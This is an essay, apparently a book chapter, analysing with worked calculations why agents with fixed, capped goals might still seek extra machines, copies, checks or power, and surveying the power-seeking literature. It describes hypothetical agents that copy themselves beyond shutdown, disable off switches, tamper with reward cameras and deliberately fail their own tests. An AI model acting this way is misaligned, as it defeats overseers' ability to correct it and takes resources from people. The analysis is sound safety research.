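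This planner can get only a limited amount of reward from a fixed set of goals. Extra means could help it master goals it otherwise never would, or collect its reward sooner, which matters if it discounts the future. Once its competence was 1 on every goal, extra means could bring no further progress. Achieving the goals faster would bring no more reward either, unless the competence measure included speed. With the logarithmic measure of failures, competence could keep rising, so there would be no such limit.

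Rewarding absolute progress leaves total reward with no upper limit, even when competence cannot exceed 1. If the agent lets its competence fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and then rebuilds it, the fall and the recovery each count as 0.4, so every cycle earns 0.8. With ordinary learning progress, the cycle earns zero in total. Discounting makes that total negative because the loss comes first. If the reward counted only rises, each cycle would earn 0.4.

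The absolute value of progress is a good guide to where practice is needed, but it would be a bad quantity to maximise, because a planner rewarded for it could gain by neglecting its skills, failing its own tests on purpose or making its surroundings less stable. Keeping a spare copy of its trained policy would protect its performance but remove one source of reward. The arm in *CURIOUS* has no such incentive, because its program does not plan for future progress.

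### How mastered goals become interesting again

An agent can lose a skill even if its goals stay the same. The arm in *CURIOUS* uses a single neural network for all its skills, so training on one can damage another. In one run, the arm had mastered lifting the cube to a chosen point, but its success rate dropped after about 80,000 attempts. The absolute value of its learning progress on that skill rose, and the program gave the skill more practice.

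Since they could not trigger forgetting on demand, Colas and colleagues also created a fault. The arm learned four skills, including pushing the second cube. After 237,500 attempts, they permanently shifted the arm's perception of that cube's position by 0.05 simulation units. The average success rate across the four skills fell by about a quarter. In ten runs with each version, the one that chose goals by learning progress took an average of 43,000 attempts to regain 95% of its earlier performance, and the one that chose them at random took 78,000. Both versions recovered because both trained on the same reward for achieving goals, and learning progress only directed more of the practice to the damaged skill.

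Learning progress takes time to reflect such a change, and more time to return to zero. Suppose each window contains 100 tests, and competence at one skill jumps to a new level. The arm needs 200 tests of that skill before both windows contain only results from the new level. It tests itself in a tenth of its attempts and divides the tests among four skills, so this takes about 8,000 attempts. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the delay makes the arm keep practising goals it has already mastered and respond slowly to goals that have just become learnable.

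Forestier and colleagues' robot reacts differently to a loss of skill because its program does not use the absolute value of progress. If average progress in a group of goals is zero or negative, the robot practises that group only in the 20% of choices it makes at random. It practises a forgotten skill more often only after this random practice has started to restore it.

Outside a laboratory, changes like the sensor fault may keep occurring, because parts wear out and other people alter the software that an agent depends on. When a change lowers the agent's success rate, the rate can rise again, so a plain success score and learning progress can both start giving reward again on a goal that the agent had mastered. If a website changed its layout every month, an agent that filled in forms there could have something new to learn each month while its goal stayed the same.

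## Why would a fixed goal still reward extra resources, computing power or spare copies?

An agent gains from an extra machine if it can expect more reward with the machine than without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this kind of gain as a comparison between two policies that start from the same situation. If V is the total reward the agent can expect from a policy, it has a reason to get the machine when

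V(policy that gets the machine) > V(policy that does not)

V already includes whatever the agent pays for the machine. If only success counts, V is the probability of success.

The comparison has to isolate the second machine's effect. In the sales example, the total might be ready on time more often when two machines are running only because the second machine is free on quiet days, when there are fewer sales to add up. That pattern would not give the agent a reason to start a second machine on a busy day.

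### A robot that only plays chess

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources.

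*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the reasons at more length. The chess robot's utility function, which scores outcomes by desirability, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games. Its utility function gives no negative weight to hurting people, so harming them would not deter it.

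Omohundro's chess-playing robot does not need new goals to seek extra resources. He argues that it would resist a programmer who wanted it to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But its goal of winning as many games as possible has no upper limit, while the goals of competence-driven agents often do. For example, doubling an agent's resources would not make it twice as good at putting one correct total in one file.

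Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument the form now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. He pointed out that people don't usually have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps them with many of their other goals. His thesis covers a wide range of possible final goals, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this more exact by drawing an agent's preferences at random. A designer with a fixed list of goals only needs to know whether extra means help with those goals, and they can help in several ways even when each goal has a maximum score.

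### Speed

If the reward shrinks with delay, anything that shortens the task increases the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a second machine that cut a task from 100 steps to 50 would raise the value of an attempt from 0.37 to 0.61, even though the reward for the goal can never exceed 1.

Few tasks speed up so evenly. Suppose that 20 of the 100 steps go on fetching files and waiting for replies, and the other 80 are calculations that the agent can divide among k equally fast machines. The task then takes

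T = 20 + 80/k

steps. Two machines finish in 60 steps, which makes success worth 0.55. Four finish in 40 steps, for 0.67, and eight in 30 steps, for 0.74. Each doubling adds less than the one before, and no number of machines can raise the value above 0.82, because the 20 steps of fetching and waiting remain. To go further, the agent would need a different kind of means, such as a faster connection or direct access to the files.

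Getting a second machine also takes time. The machine saves 40 steps, so the agent gains nothing on this attempt if getting it takes 40 steps or more. Omohundro argues that agents will prefer to acquire resources quickly because they can then use them for longer.

Extra computing power can improve decisions as well as speed them up. Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to value better reasoning for this reason, but he notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He cites the sea squirt as an animal that gives up some of its intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

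### Reliability

Extra means can also pay for more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.9, two attempts succeed with probability 0.99 and three with probability 0.999. The second attempt adds 0.09 to a score based on the probability of success, and the third adds only 0.009. If the score is instead the negative base-2 logarithm of the failure rate, each extra attempt adds 3.32, because it cuts the failure rate to a tenth. A third machine that makes one more attempt therefore adds little to the first score, but it adds as much to the logarithmic score as the second machine did.

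An agent with no deadline could make the three attempts one after another on the machine it already has. More machines help if time is short, or if a failed attempt prevents another on the same equipment.

The formula also assumes that one success is enough and that the agent can recognise it. Three machines might each calculate the year's sales and produce different totals, but the agent can put only one total in the file. If it goes by majority vote, it needs at least two machines to be right, which has a probability of 0.972. If it could identify the correct total, for example by checking the company's bank records, its chance of success would rise to 0.999. Access to such records would therefore add 0.027 to the chance of success, even for an agent whose only goal is the total.

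Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which tests the convergence thesis, offers some support for a general preference of this kind. He uses decision theory to examine agents whose basic desires are selected at random, and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias makes such choices more likely across the whole range of desires, but doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will make them.

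### Robustness

More attempts are no help if the agent loses something that every attempt depends on, such as its data, its trained policy or the machine it runs on. Redundancy means spare copies or alternative routes that keep a goal achievable when one part fails. If a copy of the sales records survives until noon with probability 0.95, two independent copies leave at least one with probability

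1 − 0.05² = 0.9975

The spare copy cuts the chance of losing everything from 5% to 0.25%.

Real copies often share risks. If the two always fail together, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 0.95. In a less extreme case, a power cut destroys every copy at once with probability 0.02, while each copy taken alone still has a 0.95 chance of surviving. With f as the chance that a copy fails for some other reason when there is no power cut, about 0.031, the chance that at least one of k copies survives is

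0.98 × (1 − f^k)

For two copies this gives 0.979, and even a thousand copies could not raise it above 0.98.

Shared risks make another copy in the same building less useful but make access to a different building more valuable. In this example, a spare copy next to the original adds 0.029, and moving it to an otherwise equally safe place with an independent power supply adds another 0.018. Omohundro also argues that because damage usually affects one area, agents will have reasons to spread their information across several locations as well as to store it redundantly.

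The agent may also gain from copying itself. Bostrom observes that software can make exact duplicates, so the survival of one particular copy may matter less to it than whether something with the same goals keeps running. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, discuss agents that run copies of their own source code on additional machines. If people shut down the original, the copies may not receive the shutdown command. A spare copy made to guard against disk failure could therefore also protect the agent from being shut down, whether or not the agent had planned for that.

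These benefits last only as long as the goal does. The sales agent can use spare copies until noon, but once somebody has scored the file, its reward no longer depends on whether any copy survives. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future.

### Checking

An agent can also use extra resources to make sure that it has succeeded. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and which always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Once it has made them, it could verify that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. It could then keep running more tests in case the earlier ones had missed something.

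The benefit shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Suppose that the agent puts the chance of a mistake at 0.01 after making the paperclips, and that each round of tests finds and corrects nine-tenths of any mistakes that remain. After n rounds, the chance that a mistake is still there is

0.01 × 0.1^n

The first round adds 0.009 to the probability of success, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. All the rounds together can add at most 0.01, but every further round still adds something.

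Bostrom returned to the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on the book, summarises a version with ten paperclips, in which the agent always gains more by becoming more certain that it has met its goal than by stopping. As Bostrom stated in his earlier paper, the conclusion holds only if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action offers it higher expected utility.

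To be useful, checks must also be able to change what the agent does. Bostrom explains elsewhere in the paper that, in standard models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision. If the paperclip agent had run out of wire and could not repair or replace a faulty clip, finding one would not improve its chances. The agent would therefore also have a reason to keep spare wire, so that it could replace any faulty clips it found.

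Whether a competence-driven agent gains from extra resources depends on what produces its reward. Baranes and Oudeyer's program scores each attempt when the hand stops, and no later check can change that score. The sales agent could gain by adding up the figures twice before noon, but not after. An agent could keep gaining from checks if its reward depended on whether the paperclips really existed, however long it took to find out.

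### A reward that never exceeds 1

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations such as a reward signal. They argue that the agent can never fully separate the signal from what its designers meant it to represent. A large reward might mean that people are pleased with the state of the world or that sending the reward itself pleased them, and no observation can rule out the second possibility.

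*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation about the paper, explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. So far, the reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so an agent with no strong assumptions would find it plausible that either one determines its reward. If it could test this without risking much reward, it might put a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, and from then on it would try to maximise the number the camera sees.

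Once the agent can keep the camera pointed at a 1, its reward cannot go any higher. But according to the article, it would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people could damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce that risk.

A simple model, which is not from the paper, gives an idea of how much this protection could be worth. Suppose that the agent receives 1 at every step until something destroys the camera, which happens with probability h per step. If γ is 0.99, the total it can expect is

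1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − h))

If h is 0.01, the total is about 50. Reducing h to 0.001 raises the total to 91, and reducing it to 0.0001 raises it to 99. The agent reaches the maximum of 100 only if h is exactly zero. Both the reward per step and the total are capped here, but every reduction in risk still raises the total.

A designer's list of goals would do little to prevent this. A competence-driven agent also gets its reward from a program that compares an outcome with a goal. If the agent could control the images that reached that program, it could get the maximum reward for every goal without achieving any. It would then have a reason to protect its control over the images, and the extra means useful for that might be unrelated to the listed goals.

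The article concludes that such an agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and leave none for their survival. This further assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in direct competition. It also goes much further than the claim that more protection always helps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes pursuing useful means from pursuing them to a catastrophic extent, and argues that the leading arguments do not establish that agents would do the latter.

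### Paying once and gaining every time

A small gain may not justify the cost of getting an extra machine for a single attempt, but many competence-driven agents attempt the same goals again and again. If the machine costs K units of reward and adds g to every later attempt, it has paid for itself after

n = K / g

attempts. With a cost of 5 and a gain of 0.01, that takes 500 attempts. On a goal that the agent pursues once, the machine would leave it 4.99 units worse off. If the agent pursues the goal 10,000 times, the machine brings a net gain of 95.

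The table applies the same cost of 5 to the larger gains calculated above.

| Extra means | Value of an attempt without it | Value with it | Attempts until it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that halves a task of 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.61 | 21 |
| A machine that allows a second independent attempt | 0.90 | 0.99 | 56 |
| A spare copy that fails independently | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 106 |
| Equipment for a round of checks | 0.99 | 0.999 | 556 |

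Omohundro argues that an agent gains more the sooner it improves its efficiency, because it has to discover and install a better algorithm only once but benefits for the rest of its existence. Bostrom applies this reasoning on a much larger scale. If an agent could build a spacecraft that copied itself, a single launch could let it gather resources from a large part of the universe, so even resources of marginal value might be worth collecting.

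A single purchase, such as a faster computer or a spare copy of the trained policy, may also help with every goal on the list. If the list has 100 goals and the agent attempts each of them five times a day, a gain of 0.01 per attempt covers a cost of 5 in one day. The time this takes depends on the number of attempts, not the number of goals, so a machine used for a single goal attempted 500 times a day would recover its cost just as quickly. Shortening the list weakens the incentive if it leads the agent to make fewer attempts, or if the machine doesn't help with the remaining goals.

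Repetition matters even more for spare copies, because the risks accumulate. Suppose that each copy of the trained policy has a 0.95 chance of surviving any given day, and that losing every copy would end the agent's work. A single copy has only a 21% chance of lasting 30 days. Two independent copies, with any failed copy replaced each night, give the policy a 93% chance of lasting that long.

The agent can also move extra resources from one use to another. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, an agent divides its resources so that a little more would add the same expected utility in any use. A second machine might first make the agent faster. Once further speed added little reward, the agent could use the machine for more attempts, backups or checks. The machine stops being useful only when none of these uses can raise the reward.

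Discounting can make a purchase not worthwhile, because the cost comes before the gains. If the agent discounts by a factor of 0.99 from one attempt to the next, a gain of 0.01 on every future attempt is worth at most 1 unit today, which is less than a cost of 5. With a factor of 0.999, the gains are worth up to 10 units and cover the cost after about 690 attempts. But discounting does not by itself set a date after which expansion no longer makes sense, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent that discounts resources it would obtain in the distant future also discounts the cost of obtaining them by the same factor.

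### What the agent and its surroundings must be like

These calculations show what would raise an agent's reward. The agent will do those things only if it plans, meaning that it predicts the effects of its options and chooses accordingly, or if training has given it habits with the same result. The robot arm's program doesn't plan and has no such habits.

*Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether trained agents plan for reward in the way the argument requires. The essay describes value iteration, a method in which a large reward in one state raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it, then of the states before those. If the process runs long enough, even a reward on the other side of the world determines what the agent does now. The essay objects that these conditions do not hold in the real world. An agent that never came across a second machine in training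 could not have learned from the reward it would bring. That lack of experience is less of a safeguard if the agent can reason about things it has never tried, as an agent built on a language model might when it writes a plan before acting.

The agent's predictions also have to be roughly right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may fail or make things worse. In the power-cut example, an agent that wrongly assumed its copies were independent would expect a spare in the same building to add 0.0475, when it would actually add 0.029. If making the spare carried a penalty of 0.04, the agent would make it and end up worse off.

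Extra resources also have to be obtainable. Bostrom accepts that agents may often not find it worthwhile to seek more resources if they lack easy ways to acquire them or turn them into something useful. Omohundro is less willing to rely on such barriers, arguing in his talk that an intelligent system will treat a barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to do what it cannot do itself. The agent would then have a reason to look for a way around the barrier, though there may not be one.

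The argument also assumes that the cost to other people is missing from the agent's reward. For a single attempt, the net gain from taking a colleague's machine is

g − K − w × H

where g is the gain to the agent, K is its own cost, H is the harm to other people and w is the weight its reward gives to that harm. In the sales example, g is 0.15, the amount by which the second machine raised the chance of finishing on time. If the agent can take the machine at no cost to itself, K is 0. The colleague may lose a day's work, but if w is 0, the net gain is still 0.15. If the reward included a penalty of 0.5 for the colleague's lost day, taking the machine would leave the agent 0.35 worse off.

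The same assumption affects how an agent acquires things. Omohundro's list of ways to get resources from others runs from trade to theft and murder, and in his account an agent has no prior reason to care whom it hurts. It would trade if trading served its goal better than the alternatives. The threat of punishment could make theft less worthwhile, but only if the punishment lowered the agent's reward and the agent expected to be caught.

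## When is the gain too small to act on?

An extra machine can raise an agent's chance of success and still not be worth getting, because the agent may lose time fetching it or end up worse off if the attempt goes wrong. Suppose that an agent has n attempts left at its goals. It succeeds at each with probability p, and would succeed with probability p′ if it had the machine. Trying to get the machine takes the time of d attempts, costs K units of reward and works with probability q. If it fails, somebody shuts the agent down for good. Trying pays only if

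q × (n − d) × p′ − K > n × p

The right-hand side is the number of successes the agent can expect if it carries on with what it has.

### Delay and risk

Suppose an agent already succeeds with probability 0.99, and a machine would raise this to 0.9999. If the agent is certain to get the machine by giving up five attempts, doing so increases its expected number of successes only if it started with more than 505 attempts. For an agent that succeeds with probability 0.05, starting with six attempts is enough to make the same machine worthwhile.

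Risk affects the comparison differently. If getting the machine takes no time and costs nothing, n cancels out and the condition becomes

q > p / p′

A longer future gives the agent more time to benefit from the machine, but also more to lose if the gamble fails. The agent at 0.99 should therefore gamble only if the gamble's chance of success is above about 99%, however many attempts it has left, while the agent at 0.05 should gamble whenever that chance is above about 5%.

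| Success rate without the machine | Attempts needed if getting the machine uses up five | Chance of getting the machine above which the gamble pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 51 | 90.0% |
| 0.99 | 506 | 99.0% |
| 0.999 | 5,556 | 99.9% |

A maximum score therefore weakens the incentive on easy goals, where the agent is already close to the maximum, but has little effect on hard goals, where the agent could still gain nearly the whole reward and has little to lose.

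These thresholds depend on how bad a failed attempt is. If failure leaves the agent with a success rate of f instead of zero, the threshold becomes (p − f) / (p′ − f). For the agent with a success rate of 0.99, raising f from zero to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 99% to 90%. If f is 0.99, because nobody notices or minds the attempt, the threshold is zero and any chance of getting the machine is worth taking.

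Whether a gain is too small to act on also depends on how competence is measured. On the logarithmic scale of failures, a success rate of 0.99 scores 6.64, one of 0.9999 scores 13.29, and total failure scores 0. An agent rewarded on that scale that already succeeds 99 times in 100 should risk total failure to reach 0.9999 whenever its chance of reaching it is above 50%.

Greater skill can make an agent more or less willing to gamble on getting the machine, because it leaves less to gain but can also make the attempt more likely to work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without the machine and has an 80% chance of getting it should not try. A more capable agent might succeed 99% of the time without the machine and have a 99.5% chance of getting it, so trying would slightly raise its chance of success. But if it believes that chance is 99.5% when it is really 95%, it will try and lower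 its chance of success from 99% to 95%.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers an agent that can stay where it is or risk a bad outcome for the chance of a stronger position. He proves that if the stronger position offers better prospects whatever the agent wants, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk. A 94% risk of total failure is small enough for the agent at 0.05, but 1% is slightly too much for the agent at 0.99.

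### Fetching one cup of coffee

Tarsney also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even a robot with only this modest goal has some reason to keep itself running. The strength of that reason depends on how long the robot's reward continues.

Suppose that fetching a cup of coffee takes a robot ten minutes, and that each minute there is a 0.1% chance that somebody switches it off. The chance of being switched off during the errand is about 1%, so disabling the off switch could raise the robot's chance of success by at most one percentage point. If disabling the switch took a minute and made the coffee late 2% of the time, the robot would do better to set off at once. But the gain is much larger if the robot is rewarded for every cup it ever fetches. It can expect to run for about 1,000 minutes before somebody switches it off,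 which is long enough to fetch 100 cups, but it might fetch thousands if it disabled the switch.

A designer can shorten the horizon by ending the reward when the errand ends, or by discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a cup delivered 1,000 minutes from now counts for 0.00004 of a cup delivered immediately. Either method removes the benefit of actions that take a long time to help, such as building a second robot.

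A short horizon helps less against means that work immediately. If someone is already reaching for the off switch, the robot could lose the whole errand, and blocking their hand would save it. An agent on a networked computer might be able to start another machine in seconds, well within an ordinary task's time limit.

Shortening the horizon can even make gambling more attractive, because it reduces what the agent has to lose. For example, an agent might have 100 goals that it attempts equally often, succeeding with probability 0.99 at 99 of them and 0.05 at the last. If a failed attempt to get the machine would end its work on all 100, the agent should gamble only when its chance of getting the machine is above about 98%, its current average success rate. If the designer instead restarts the agent for every task and rewards it only for the current one, the agent should gamble on the hard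 task whenever its chance is above 5%, because failing would no longer lose it any reward from the 99 easy goals.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler relies on limits of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AI systems can do useful work as a set of services, each performing tasks with bounded time and resources, and that such tasks give a system little reason to make long-term plans of its own. The argument is strong for slow investments but weaker for resources, because a budget of one machine restrains an agent only if the agent cannot exceed it or loses reward by doing so. If the task needs three machines, the agent would benefit from breaking the budget, and a deadline would make the extra machines more useful.

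### What most goals have in common

The calculations so far need a particular goal and a particular success rate. Several researchers have instead tried to prove that power helps with most goals, whatever they are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

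POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total of discounted reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move permanently to one other, the current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

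Turner and colleagues define what holds for "most" goals by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of these arrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

In a small example of the count, an agent comes to a fork and cannot turn back. The left path leads to one state that the agent can never leave. The right path leads to three states, and the agent can settle in any of them. One of the four states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. In three of the four possible cases, the reward is on the right and the agent should go that way.

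Turner and colleagues prove that when only the long-run average reward matters, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay for good, as long as there are others. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, death likewise leads straight to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

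The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. They also require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't see the whole situation. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

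Whether an agent is optimal matters because a state can offer choices that the agent will never find. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of power that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find. Under this definition, a weak agent may have more power in a place with a few obvious options than in one with many hidden ones.

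Even an optimal agent sometimes does better by passing up the more powerful position. In one environment that Turner and colleagues built, moving north leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and moving north-east leads to one with a power of 0.67, but north is the better move for only a third of random reward functions. Power is an average of how well the agent could do across all goals, so large gains for a minority of goals can raise it even when the other move is better for most goals.

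### Why one list is different

The three-quarters figure at the fork describes all four arrangements together. If the designer has put the reward on the left, the agent should always go left, and the other three arrangements make no difference to it. If the reward is on the right, the agent should always go right, which is a stronger conclusion than the theorem gives. A designer with a fixed list of goals knows where the rewards are and doesn't need to count the places they might have been. For example, the sales agent has a reason to avoid shutdown until somebody has scored its file, but not afterwards, regardless of what most agents would do.

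Later work removes some of the theorem's assumptions but still draws conclusions about most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does not require the agent to be optimal. It covers a wide range of decision-making procedures that can be directed towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any that choose by expected utility. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems and predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

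That condition may often fail. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the original theorem, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He was criticizing how people apply the theorem, and the mathematics still stands.

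### Taking from one place to improve another

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, come closer to comparing gains with costs. Thorstad (2024) describes their model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and acts in each of them, and the resources it uses in a region may produce more. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the states of the regions over a fixed number of steps.

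A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in and sometimes more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, taking a cheap lunch there never makes the agent worse off. If it can also use the proceeds to gain utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region in some way. If the agent cares about the region a little, so that the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most c, every optimal strategy still extracts resources there when the gain elsewhere is more than c.

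Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is unspent, spent or disordered. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning an unspent bit, which makes the bit disordered, and can use a unit of energy to turn a spent bit back into an unspent one. Suppose the agent values each unspent bit at 3 in region A and at 1 in region B. Burning a bit in B to restore one in A then leaves it with 2 more units of value at every later step, so it keeps doing this while A has spent bits to restore. Once A has none, the agent loses 1 unit of value by burning another bit in B and gains nothing.

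A fixed list of goals is like region A because there is a limited amount to restore. The agent stops needing resources once A is full, but it may have burned most of B by then. If it placed no value on B, it would have no reason to spare any of it.

According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, anyone who claims that a machine indifferent to people would leave them alone has to show that the resources it could take aren't worth the effort of acquiring them. This could well be true for a machine with a few easy goals, since the gain is small. It would be harder to show for a machine with a demanding goal and easy access to what people own.

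Thorstad finds the theorems unsurprising. An agent that cared nothing for humanity would obviously treat it badly, just as he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But designers choose the weights in such a model. If they gave a large weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources towards people instead of away from them. He also complains that the agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so.

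His point about weights depends on designers including them, which a list of goals doesn't do by itself. As with the colleague's lost day in the sales example, the designer would have to add the weight separately or rely on the agent having learned some concern for other people in training.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. The third and strongest is that agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people,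 fairness and the law.

The first claim may be true of an agent on a fixed list even if the others are not. A second machine would help the agent, but may be too expensive or too risky to pursue. The maximum score limits how much the agent could gain from even the most extreme means. For the agent at 0.99, all the computers in the world could add only 0.01 to its chance of success at each attempt. That gain would still be enough to act on if the computers were free and the agent gave no weight to their owners, so the maximum score alone cannot rule out the strongest claim.

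Thorstad challenges the counting argument with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can't leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' method implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if agents would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, then the number of states doesn't reliably predict what they will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

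The coffee robot illustrates the second possibility. There is no coffee in Dreamland, so the robot has no reason to go there, however many sheep there are to count. But it still has no reason to accept shutdown before the errand is over. Thorstad's example weakens the inference from numbers of states to behaviour, but not the ordinary reason for staying switched on.

He also argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Similarly, a well-trained agent may have harmless values for good reasons, even if most rearrangements of them would be harmful.

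How reassuring this is depends on the training. Thorstad acknowledges that agents sometimes learn the wrong goal. One agent trained to open chests learned to collect keys instead, and then ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. He replies that such examples come from very simple systems. When he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its search for a cancer cure, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model recognises the problem, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a hard task if its training had rewarded only success.

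### Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents

Gallow's list of common instrumental goals is more limited than Omohundro's or Bostrom's. According to Thorstad's summary, if we assume little about an agent's designers, the list contains only the bias towards leaving less to chance and preferences for keeping options open and keeping present goals. Gallow doubts that these would lead an agent to take power from people, because a world with fewer agents to deal with might offer it fewer options.

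He also warns against definitions that make the answer trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney quotes this objection in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and tries to avoid it by defining power without reference to the agent's own ends. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

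Real choices seldom work out so neatly, because each option usually rules out something that another allows. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof uses two options, which are easy to follow with four possible outcomes:

- Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome. The other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
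- Option B lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2. The other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

An easy-to-please agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 from option A, by ruling out the bad outcome, and 0.83 from option B. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 0.33 from option A and 0.5 from option B. The first agent therefore chooses A and the second chooses B, so no single ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices.

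Competence-driven agents should differ in the same way in what they try to acquire. An agent that nearly always succeeds would benefit mostly from protection against the few things that could go wrong, such as a spare copy of its data. One that nearly always fails would benefit from anything that could make success more likely, such as more computing power, even if it made other things less secure.

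Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour when agents have a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No position could be much better than that for any goal, so the problem of comparing different kinds of power largely disappears. He adds that an agent might still not seek such power if its prospects were already very good or if seeking it had serious downsides. He expects convergence to be a much weaker guide in a world with many powerful actors, where even the strongest cannot hope for absolute power.

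Agents with easy goals fit his exception. If absolute power would raise an agent's success rate from 0.99 to 1, and a failed attempt to get it would mean total failure, the attempt would need a better than 99% chance of working. If the agent's success rate were 0.05 instead, the attempt would only need a better than 5% chance. Tarsney also says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason for people to worry.

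An agent can sometimes seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has less because the others have it too. But when the sales agent and its colleague both need the same machine before noon, any control one gains over it leaves the other with less.

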